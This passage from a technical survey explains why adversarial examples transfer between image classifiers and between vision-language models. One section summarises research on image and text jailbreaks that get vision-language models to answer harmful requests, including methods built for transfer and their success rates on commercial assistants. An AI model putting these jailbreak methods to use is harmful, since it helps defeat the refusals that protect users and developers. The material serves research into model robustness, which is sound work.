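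When the target had been trained with an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew only to 0.63, and attacks of length 5 still crossed the target's boundary easily. Later training methods protect much better. In tests on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 about 90% of the time and an adversarially trained one less than 3% of the time.

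### One perturbation for many inputs

Some perturbations transfer even though no model was used to make them. A linear classifier that is accurate on two classes must give them different average scores. Shifting an input from one class towards the other by half the distance between the class averages therefore brings a typical score to the boundary. Models with hidden layers respond similarly if the shift also moves their internal features towards the other class's average.

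Tramèr and colleagues tried this on 3s and 7s, shifting every image of a class in the same direction by an L2 distance of 4. People could still read the digits, though some images contained a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
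| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved a theorem about when the shift fools a model, but it guarantees only that the probability of an error is above zero. The proof also underestimates how much sideways movement in feature space can counteract the shift. If the model's weights have a cosine of Δ with the line between the class averages, their cosine with a perpendicular direction can be as large as √(1 − Δ²), but the proof uses a limit of 1 − Δ. For the quadratic model, Δ is 0.51, so the limit should be 0.86 instead of 0.49. The theorem's condition should therefore be stricter, but the accuracies in the table don't depend on the theorem.

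A universal perturbation is a single change applied to pictures of every class. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built one by going through a set of photographs. Whenever the current perturbation didn't fool the network on a photograph, they added the smallest extra change that would, while keeping the total within a fixed limit. With changes of at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps, a perturbation computed for one network also fooled other architectures on more than half of the photographs. This suggests that the directions towards the decision boundary are related across photographs, so an attack can transfer across both inputs and models.

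How often an attack transfers depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Djilani and colleagues found that a universal perturbation built on a standard network fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 7.11% of photographs at a budget of 4/255. The rate was about 71% with another standard source network and a budget that was apparently 16/255.

### A dataset on which transfer fails

Attacks don't always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate on the same task and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a dataset they built from images of 3s and 7s. On the original images, a linear and a quadratic classifier were both more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them.

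The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every picture. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s, so the sign of their product identifies the class perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute this product, but a linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of the pixels, and neither pixel's sign predicts the class by itself.

After training on the new digits, both models were still vulnerable to attack, but to different changes. The linear model made errors when an attack altered the digit's strokes, and the quadratic model did when an attack reversed the relation between the two central pixels. Neither attack transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both models.

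Each attack exploits a useful pattern in the pictures that the other model hardly uses. The example is artificial, and image classifiers with different architectures may differ less from each other than a linear model does from a quadratic one. But it shows that two models can both be accurate and fragile without attacks transferring between them.

### Current transfer rates

On ordinary photographs, attacks now transfer very well if the budget is large. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The table shows how often each target gave a wrong answer after an untargeted attack built on a ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other ordinary targets are convolutional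 networks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 41.9% |
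| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

An attack that takes ten small steps fools the source network much more often than one that takes a single large step, but it fools every other ordinary network less often. The longer search exploits details of the source that the targets lack. Momentum reduces this problem by carrying part of each earlier gradient into the next step. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from points near the current picture, and MEF searches for points around which the loss stays high. OPS combines random transformations of the picture with random perturbations during the search. The results support the idea that smoothing out the source's peculiarities helps transfer, though these attacks also differ in other ways.

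Much of the error in the adversarially trained network's column may have nothing to do with transfer. The error rate stays near 40% under very different attacks, and it counts every wrong answer, including any the network would have given without an attack.

### The same mistake or a different one

Targeted attacks are a stricter test of transfer. The 2016 paper *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that they transfer much less often than untargeted ones. The same was true in the newer benchmark for three of its strongest attacks, including BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture during the search, and L2T, which learns which transformations to use at each step.

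| Attack and goal | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR, any wrong class | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 44.8% |
| BSR, chosen class | 27.2% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| L2T, any wrong class | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 48.6% |
| L2T, chosen class | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| OPS, any wrong class | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
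| OPS, chosen class | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 45.2% |

The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for ten, so a shorter search can't explain the targeted attacks' lower success rates. The OPS result on the adversarially trained network is an unexplained outlier, since most other targeted attacks almost never fooled that network.

With 1,000 classes, even a targeted success rate of 15% is far above chance. Noise that only damages the picture would rarely make two networks choose the same wrong class. When a targeted attack transfers, both networks must respond to some of the same information and associate it with the same class.

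In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) also divided successful untargeted attacks into those where the target network makes the same mistake as the source and those where it chooses a different wrong class. Shared mistakes were common, but different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every perturbation size they tested. To explain the different mistakes, they proposed that two networks can detect the same fragile pattern but use it differently. This would also explain why untargeted transfer alone is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

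### Faults in earlier comparisons

Many published comparisons make new attacks look better than they are. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several methods, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, transferred worse than the older VMI-FGSM. Researchers had sometimes left out strong earlier attacks, or had compared attacks of different kinds that an attacker could combine.

Technical choices also affect the measured results. The newer standard ResNet weights were trained with stronger image augmentation and are harder to fool, so results on old and new weights aren't comparable. Some researchers test perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, although an attacker would usually have to save them as image files, which rounds the values. Some attacks evaluate many copies of an image at each step, so their higher success comes partly from extra computation.

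In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, L2T does at least as well as Everywhere on every model and averages 56.6%, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere. Yet they describe Everywhere as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the input. Both averages include the source network, which inflates them as measures of transfer.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that an untargeted perturbation of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to lower accuracy on many models, even if those models share no sensitive direction. They recommend using a budget of 4/255 for untargeted attacks, switching to targeted attacks for larger budgets, and testing only on pictures that all the models classify correctly before the attack.

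### Does a robust source help?

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about attacks built on adversarially trained networks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50 sources trained to withstand L2 perturbations of different sizes. The study used each source to make 1,000 targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often several ordinary networks predicted the target class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

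| L2 budget in the source's training | Xception | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 45.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet input, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Yet training the source model with this budget nearly doubled the attack's success rate on VGG-16. Success against convolutional targets peaked at this budget and fell as the source became more robust. Attacks on the transformers worked better with a somewhat more robust source.

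Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust source network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, even though ordinary networks don't overlap much with one another. To test this, they altered a picture until its hidden-layer values in the source matched those of another picture, then checked whether its hidden-layer values in the target network changed in the same way. The changes transferred much better from slightly robust sources than from standard or very robust ones. A very robust source may not use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it doesn't change those patterns.

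Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded more broadly that adversarial training makes networks better sources of transferable attacks in general. They built untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones. They reported accuracy after the attacks, but the robust targets were also less accurate on clean pictures. The table therefore adds the share of originally correct answers that the attacks removed, calculated from average accuracy before and after.

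| Source | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Attacks built on robust models transfer much better than attacks built on standard models when the target is robust, and somewhat better when the target is standard. A standard source can work better when the two models have closely related architectures. Attacks built on a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while attacks built on a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%.

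Djilani and colleagues, by contrast, found that with a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks crafted on standard models fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more often than attacks crafted on robust models, by an average of 35 percentage points. Against robust targets, attacks crafted on robust models did better by an average of about six points. For example, an attack called GHOST fooled a robust Swin-L transformer 0.53% of the time when crafted on a standard model and 8.16% of the time when crafted on a robust one.

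The overlap is considerable despite those low rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compare targets that differ in robustness by dividing the success rate of a transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the same target. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled the Swin-L about 26% of the time when given full access to it. The transferred GHOST attack from the robust source was almost a third as successful as this strong direct attack, while the one from the standard source was only 2% as successful.

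The studies differ mainly in how robust their sources were and how large a change the attacker could make:

| Study | Source's robustness | Attack | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Slight to high | Targeted, 16/255 | Better at first, then worse | Better as robustness rises |
| Awad and colleagues | Trained at 2/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Somewhat better | Much better |
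| Djilani and colleagues | High | Untargeted, 4/255 | Much worse | Better |

The robust source models in Awad and colleagues' study were trained against changes of at most 2/255, while the attacks could be as large as 16/255. Attacks of that size can alter the sturdier patterns that a mildly robust network uses, and ordinary networks use many of those patterns too. Djilani and colleagues used a much more robust source and limited attacks to 4/255. Attacks that small can do little to sturdy patterns. Changing fragile patterns would fool an ordinary target, but those patterns hardly affect the source, so the attacker can't use the source to work out how to change them.

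This explanation reconciles the findings, but no study has varied source robustness, target robustness and attack budget together. Springer and colleagues kept the attack budget fixed and found that attacks on convolutional targets still succeeded less often as the source became more robust, so the budget can't be the whole explanation. The most consistent finding across the studies is that robust networks are vulnerable to attacks built on other robust networks.

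Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the same pattern with stricter tests and a plain PGD attack. Attacks could transfer poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one was robust, and better between robust networks with different architectures. Purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before a picture reaches the classifier, also shared weaknesses. Attacks built through one purifier defeated others 80.4% of the time on average, at 4/255. An attacker may therefore be able to use a published defence to attack a private one of the same kind, and switching randomly between similar defences may add little protection.

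### Do the perturbations affect people?

If networks share sensitivities because they learn similar patterns from natural images, people might share some of them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a stage to several networks that imitates the early processing of the human eye, then built perturbations that fooled those networks at once. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, then a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

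The perturbations lowered people's accuracy. The same perturbations did less harm when the researchers turned them upside down before adding them, so a general loss of picture quality can't account for the result. When the picture belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from, they tended to choose the one that the perturbation favoured. The changes were large, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, and the brief display made the task unusually difficult.

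In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version contained a perturbation that made networks predict "cat". People chose it more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps. The preference was slight, and a forced choice can reveal a bias far too weak to change what someone would call the picture. A perturbation that reliably flips a network's answer thus influences people in the same direction, but only faintly.

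## Why some image attacks fail to carry over between vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and answers in text. Many of these models combine a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connector network that translates the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read, and the language model itself. Attackers often try to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Two studies in 2024 found that pictures altered to jailbreak one vision-language model hardly ever jailbroke another, even though altered pictures transfer between image classifiers and some text jailbreaks found on open language models also work on commercial ones.

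### Two failed searches

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models, including 18 they built. Each attack was a single picture meant to jailbreak a model whatever harmful request came with it. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. A picture always worked on the model it was optimised against, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. A picture optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group.

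Attacks transferred partially, and only between nearly identical models. When the target started from the same parts as the source and trained on the same data plus some more, the attack raised its score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the source. Transfer also weakened as a model kept training. An image built to attack a model after one pass through its training data gave the same model a score of about 40% after three passes, compared with roughly 30% without an attack.

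Image attacks sometimes failed to transfer even between models that started from identical parts. An attack image made using a model whose connector and language model were trained together failed on a version whose connector was first trained alone. Attacking eight models closely related to the target at the same time brought the score near its maximum, except when that version was the target.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon, which has no connector. Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens, the units in which language models process text, and processes them together with text tokens. The paper tested image and text attacks built on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon against a larger Chameleon and LLaVA-1.6, which has a connector. The table gives the share of 80 new harmful requests that each model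 answered. The three text columns differ in the number of requests used to build the attack.

| Model | No attack | Best picture | Text, 1 request | Text, 10 requests | Text, 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B (source) | 2.5% | 72.5% | 17.5% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Chameleon-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 7.5% |

The best image attack made LLaVA comply with one more request out of 80 than it did with no attack. Text attacks also transferred erratically. One did far better than the images, but the one built on 20 requests left LLaVA slightly safer than no attack.

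The pictures may also have failed to transfer for a reason unrelated to differences between models. The researchers found them using a smooth approximation of the step that converts pictures into tokens. In a test on the model the pictures were built for, with a separate picture for each request, one kind of picture succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the approximation but on none with the real conversion. Another kind's success rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. Pictures this sensitive to a change inside the source model are unlikely to work on a different one.

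### One function, two representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes a general explanation based on what an attack changes. Attacks that change the input should transfer readily, because different models share that input. Attacks that change a model's internal representation should transfer only if the models' representations are aligned, because each model arranges its representation in its own way.

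A mathematical example makes the distinction precise. Suppose that a network turns an input x into a list φ(x) of H hidden values and computes its output as

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network stores the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation or reflection. Its output weights are Qᵀw. Since Qᵀ = Q⁻¹, the two rotations cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The networks therefore give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, both outputs become f(x + δ), so the attack does the same harm to both networks. Stevinson and colleagues' rotated networks had the same best input attack for the same reason.

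Now suppose the attacker adds a vector r directly to the hidden values. The first output changes by w·r and the second by (Qᵀw)·r = w·Qr. For a given length ε, the most harmful choice against the first network is r = εw/‖w‖, which shifts its output by ε‖w‖. The share of this shift that survives in the second network is

R = (w·Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. With two hidden values, for instance, the first network might read its output from the first value and the second network from the second. Raising the first value then changes one output and leaves the other alone.

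If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction. R is then 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√H, and its mean absolute size is about

√( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 4,096, a common width in language models, that is 1.2%. R is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the second network the wrong way. The chance that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

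### Tests inside the models

The researchers first tried universal perturbations on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the source. Perturbations added to a hidden layer worked only on the source, although all ten networks had the same architecture. This confirms the distinction between pixel and hidden-layer attacks, but the second result is expected. Nothing in training makes the fifth channel of a layer detect the same thing in two networks, so the same change to that layer need not have the same effect in both.

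Next they tested eight language models, divided into three groups by width. The attack placed a list of vectors before the request, in the space where a model represents words, but the vectors didn't have to match any actual words. The models in a group needed the same width so that the target could accept the source's vectors. These attacks overwhelmingly failed on the other models in the group, though the search for them was unstable and sometimes failed on the source as well.

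Attacks did transfer among thirteen versions of one Llama model with about 3 billion parameters: the original and twelve copies saved during further training on three datasets. Many attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were made on. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same 100 text passages was above 0.9 for any two of the thirteen versions and below 0.05 for models developed independently.

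They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the passages relative to one another. CKA exceeded 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. It can't detect the misalignment in the theorem, because rotating all of a model's vectors leaves their relations to one another unchanged. The two networks in the example therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, even though an attack on the hidden values doesn't transfer. The cosine is the relevant measure here, but the thirteen versions also have similar weights, which could help attacks transfer for other reasons.

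The last tests used sixteen vision-language models. Text-only attacks built on eight pairs of them all transferred, to varying degrees, to some of the remaining models. Image attacks on the pixels had not transferred, but attacks that skipped the connector and optimised the vectors the language model receives from it did. This suggests that transfer breaks down at the connector. The experiment doesn't produce a transferable picture, because an attacker who can supply only a picture can't insert these vectors.

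### Is a picture a change to the representation?

An image is input data, and every model receives the same pixels, so by the theorem a pixel attack should transfer perfectly between models that compute the same function. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* nevertheless treats image attacks as representation attacks in effect, because each model's connector maps images differently. The same perturbation then produces nearly orthogonal vectors in different models, which is supposed to prevent transfer.

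The theorem contradicts this last step. An input change that moves the first network's hidden values by d moves the second's by Q⁻¹d. In high dimension, these two vectors are nearly orthogonal for a random rotation, but the change harms both networks equally because the second network's weights are rotated to match. Separately trained image classifiers don't share hidden coordinates either, yet pixel attacks transfer between them. Text also passes through a table that assigns a vector to each token, and each model learns its own table.

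Schaeffer and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When two of their models had the same vision encoder, an altered picture produced the same change in the same coordinates of the encoder's output, but the attack still failed to transfer. The models must have processed that output differently, so they computed different functions of the altered picture.

More plausibly, training makes these functions agree only on ordinary pictures. Measurements on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures fit this. Just after the connector, no two models had similar vectors, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model did. The language model had evidently learned to undo the connector's peculiarities for natural pictures. A jailbreak picture may produce vectors that no natural picture does, and training doesn't teach two models to respond to such vectors in the same way, so the attack may not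 transfer. If this is right, pictures that rely on patterns the models process in the same way should still transfer.

Text jailbreaks give some support to this view. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) found that attacks asking a model to play a persona transfer far more often than requests written in a cipher. They attribute the difference to whether the attack draws on representations that the models share or on the quirks of one model. Both kinds of attack change the input, so where the attacker makes the change can't explain the difference.

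### Attacks fitted too closely to one model

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture instead that images give the attacker too many options. A text attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many possible images, a search could easily find one that works only on the attacked models. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

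Attacks on image classifiers also search through an enormous number of pictures, so that freedom can't fully explain why some image jailbreaks fail to transfer. But a jailbreak has to produce a long answer of a particular kind, so it resembles a targeted attack, and targeted attacks transfer less often between classifiers than untargeted ones.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, looked for signs that attacks on LLaVA-1.5 were closely fitted to that model. Changing the model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make a successful attack picture fail. They also blended the attack's hidden values with those of a natural picture. In the 31st layer, the attack still worked when 40% of the blend came from the natural picture, but in the 11th, that share had to stay below 10%. The attack also relied more and more on fine, high-frequency detail as the search went on.

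These findings suggest that the attacks exploit details of the source model's early layers that another model wouldn't share. To test this, Lin and colleagues designed attacks that depend less on early layers and fine detail. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, these attacks succeeded only 2 to 9 percentage points more often against three other open models with connectors. The explanation therefore seems correct but incomplete, since most of the failures remain unexplained.

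### Pictures that fool deployed models

Image perturbations do transfer to commercial systems when the goal is to change what the model recognizes in an image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered one picture in each of 1,000 pairs so that a model would mistake it for the other. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks built on separate vision-language components often transfer to complete assistants.

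These attacks change pixels, and their success shows that developing vision systems separately doesn't prevent transfer in general. Unlike the failed jailbreaks, each perturbation has to work on only one picture, and its goal is a change of visible content, which every such model has learned to recognise. Work on classifiers had already shown that aiming at shared content helps. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) altered pixels to change a network's hidden features, and their targeted attacks transferred much better than earlier ones. They took this as a sign that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. Such an attack uses one model's representation as a guide, but the next model still receives a picture.

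Requiring one perturbation to work on many pictures, as universal attacks do, makes transfer harder. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well models match pictures with captions under these attacks, and found that every attack lost much of its effect on unseen models and datasets.

Even universal jailbreak pictures do sometimes transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built one picture on a single open model and raised the average success rate on five other open models from 6% to 52% on AdvBench. On three small or older commercial models, the average rose from 20% to 32%. The attack also rephrases the request, which accounts for part of the gain. On four of the open models, the rephrased request succeeded about a quarter of the time without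 the picture and 58% of the time with it. There is no such comparison for the commercial models, so the picture's share of that smaller gain is unknown.

Cui and colleagues' adversarial image contains smooth, letter-like shapes instead of fine noise. They argue that different models recognise these shapes because many of them learn to read text in images. The finding fits the view that an attack transfers when it uses patterns the models have learned to interpret the same way. It also weakens the suggestion in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* that mismatched connectors are a natural defence. Mismatched connectors may stop an image fitted to one model's quirks, but an attacker can look for an image that doesn't depend on those quirks.

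## Images of different classes that get identical outputs

Jacobsen and colleagues held a network's output fixed and tested how much of the picture could change, whereas most of the experiments so far look for a small change to the picture that alters the output. In their networks, almost everything in the picture could change, so a picture of one thing could get exactly the same class scores as a picture of something else.

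### Pre-images

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. For a given picture x, Jacobsen and colleagues define three such sets:

- The layer pre-image contains every input that produces the same activations as x at a chosen layer.
- The score pre-image contains every input with the same class scores as x.
- The decision pre-image contains every input with the same predicted class as x.

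Each set lies inside the next, because equal activations at one layer lead to equal scores, and equal scores lead to the same answer. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* that lies in one of these pre-images of x but belongs to a different class. If G(x) stands for the activations, scores or answer, and o(x) for the true class, then

G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The definition puts no limit on the distance between x and x*.

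A network with far more input values than outputs unavoidably has large pre-images, which are sets of inputs that produce the same output. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count the directions in which an input can move without changing the output as d − r, where d is the number of input values and r is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values and a classifier gives it 1,000 scores, so r is at most 1,000. At least 149,528 independent directions therefore leave all the scores unchanged for very small steps.

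A classifier should ignore lighting and background, so some different images should get identical outputs. It is a fault, however, if an image of a dog gets the same output as an image of a cat.

### An invertible classifier

In an ordinary network it is hard to find the other members of a pre-image, because each layer discards information that nobody can recover from its output. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing. Its blocks split their input into two halves, a and b, leave a as it is, and compute

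b′ = b + g(a)

where g can be any small network. Subtracting g(a) from b′ gives b back, so the block is easy to reverse even if g is not. (Some of the blocks also rescale b.) After many blocks, the network has turned the picture into a code z with as many numbers as the picture has values. A few of these numbers, z_s, serve directly as the class scores. The rest, z_n, play no part in the classification.

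To build a metamer, the researchers took the scores from picture A and the unused variables from picture B, joined them into one code, and ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹( z_s(A), z_n(B) )

The resulting image, x*, has exactly the same scores as A, and finding it takes a single backward pass. The method guarantees the scores of x* but not its appearance. If the scores contained most of the information people use to tell classes apart, x* would show the kind of object in A, perhaps with the colours or pose of B.

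The invertible network is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary networks because its error rate on ImageNet is in the same range. Its top prediction was wrong for 29.50% of validation images, compared with 28.70% for VGG-19, 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

Jacobsen and colleagues first tried the method on a version of the concentric spheres task, in which a network had to tell apart points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. The network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. But in the plane through a data point and its metamer, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the predicted class. A second classifier, trained to predict the class from the unused variables alone, did not have this weakness in the same plane, so those variables contained information about the radius that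 the class scores lacked.

They also describe a simple rule that shows how this can happen. It computes a point's distance from the center using every coordinate except the last. In the original task, with 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3, a point on the outer sphere has a last coordinate of about 0.06. The rule makes a mistake only if that coordinate exceeds 0.61, more than ten times its typical size, which practically never happens. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that the rule can reach perfect accuracy. But raising the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 0.83 moves it to the outer sphere while the rule still places it on the inner one, an error that no amount of ordinary test data would reveal.

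x* looked like picture B for both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. The unused variables determined nearly everything a person sees, so the researchers could combine almost any visible content with any set of 1,000 class probabilities. The generated photographs looked close to natural, with occasional coloured artefacts.

Their evidence for this is the pictures themselves, including a randomly chosen batch. They didn't ask people to classify the metamers, and they didn't report how often the visible class matched B's. The joined codes are also unusual, because in a natural picture the scores and the unused variables come from the same object. A code that combines a dog's scores with a cat's unused variables may correspond to a picture that no camera would produce.

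### One picture and two reference points

Suppose A is a picture of a dog, B is a picture of a cat, and the network classifies both correctly. A third picture, x*, looks like B but gets the same scores from the network as A. This is an invariance error relative to A, because the true class has changed but the predicted class hasn't. It is also a sensitivity error relative to B, because the prediction has changed even though the true class is the same. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two errors differ only in which picture x* is compared with.

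If we consider only the labels a network assigns, the new definition adds no new mistakes. Any picture the network wrongly labels "dog" gets the same label as every dog it labels correctly, so it counts as an invariance error relative to each of those dogs. Limiting the size of the change separates the two kinds of error again, because x* may be within the limit for one reference picture and far outside it for the other.

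A misclassified picture usually has its own pattern of probabilities, and a cautious user might notice that the pattern looks odd. In this experiment, all 1,000 probabilities exactly match those for a picture of a real dog, so a user could not detect the error from the output.

### Matching hidden values in ordinary networks

The effect also occurs in a standard ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues changed pictures by gradient descent for 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between each picture's 1,000 scores and those of a chosen photograph of something else. The pictures again kept their own appearance, though their scores matched the photograph's only approximately.

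Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) described a forerunner of this attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They started with a source picture and a guide picture of another class, then searched for a picture within a small L-infinity distance of the source whose activations at a chosen hidden layer were as close as possible to the guide's. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they limited the L-infinity distance to 10/255 and targeted a late layer with 4,096 values. On average, the search reduced the distance to the guide's activations to 12% of its original size. The network assigned the guide's class to 95 of 100 altered pictures and the source's class to none, although the search never used class labels.

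The altered pictures' activations also resembled those of natural pictures. In 71% of cases, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the activations of natural pictures. Adversarial examples made by targeting only the label fitted in much less well with the natural pictures around them.

Sabour and colleagues used their attack to test the idea that networks are fragile because they are nearly linear. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture and repeated the search. At least 80% of the distance to the guide remained, whereas the search on the original network could remove half or more of it even at an early layer. Near-linearity therefore doesn't explain this attack, but it could still explain simpler ones, because matching thousands of activations is a much stricter goal than raising one class score.

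On average, 54% of the pictures built on one network also fooled other networks, but those networks usually didn't choose the guide's class. The method also had trouble with handwritten digits and some low-resolution pictures, where the allowed change sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

### Why training leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance largely to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero once a few features predict the label reliably. Training then does little to make the network use anything else that distinguishes the classes.

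They express this with mutual information. I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces our uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses no information, so the information in the picture equals the information in the whole code, which we can split in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

or, if we count the unused variables first,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The vertical bar means "given what we already know from". Cross-entropy training raises only I(y; z_s).

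If ten digits are equally common, their labels carry 3.32 bits of information. When the scores z_s identify every digit, I(y; z_s) is 3.32 bits and the unused variables z_n can add nothing, so I(y; z_n | z_s) is zero. But I(y; z_n) may still be 3.32 bits, because the unused variables can also identify every digit on their own. If someone then changes the features behind the scores and leaves the rest alone, the network misclassifies a picture that still clearly shows the original digit.

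Measurements on MNIST fit this description. After ordinary training, the scores gave the wrong class for 0.39% of test digits. A separate classifier given only the unused variables misclassified 0.34%.

### A loss that empties the unused variables

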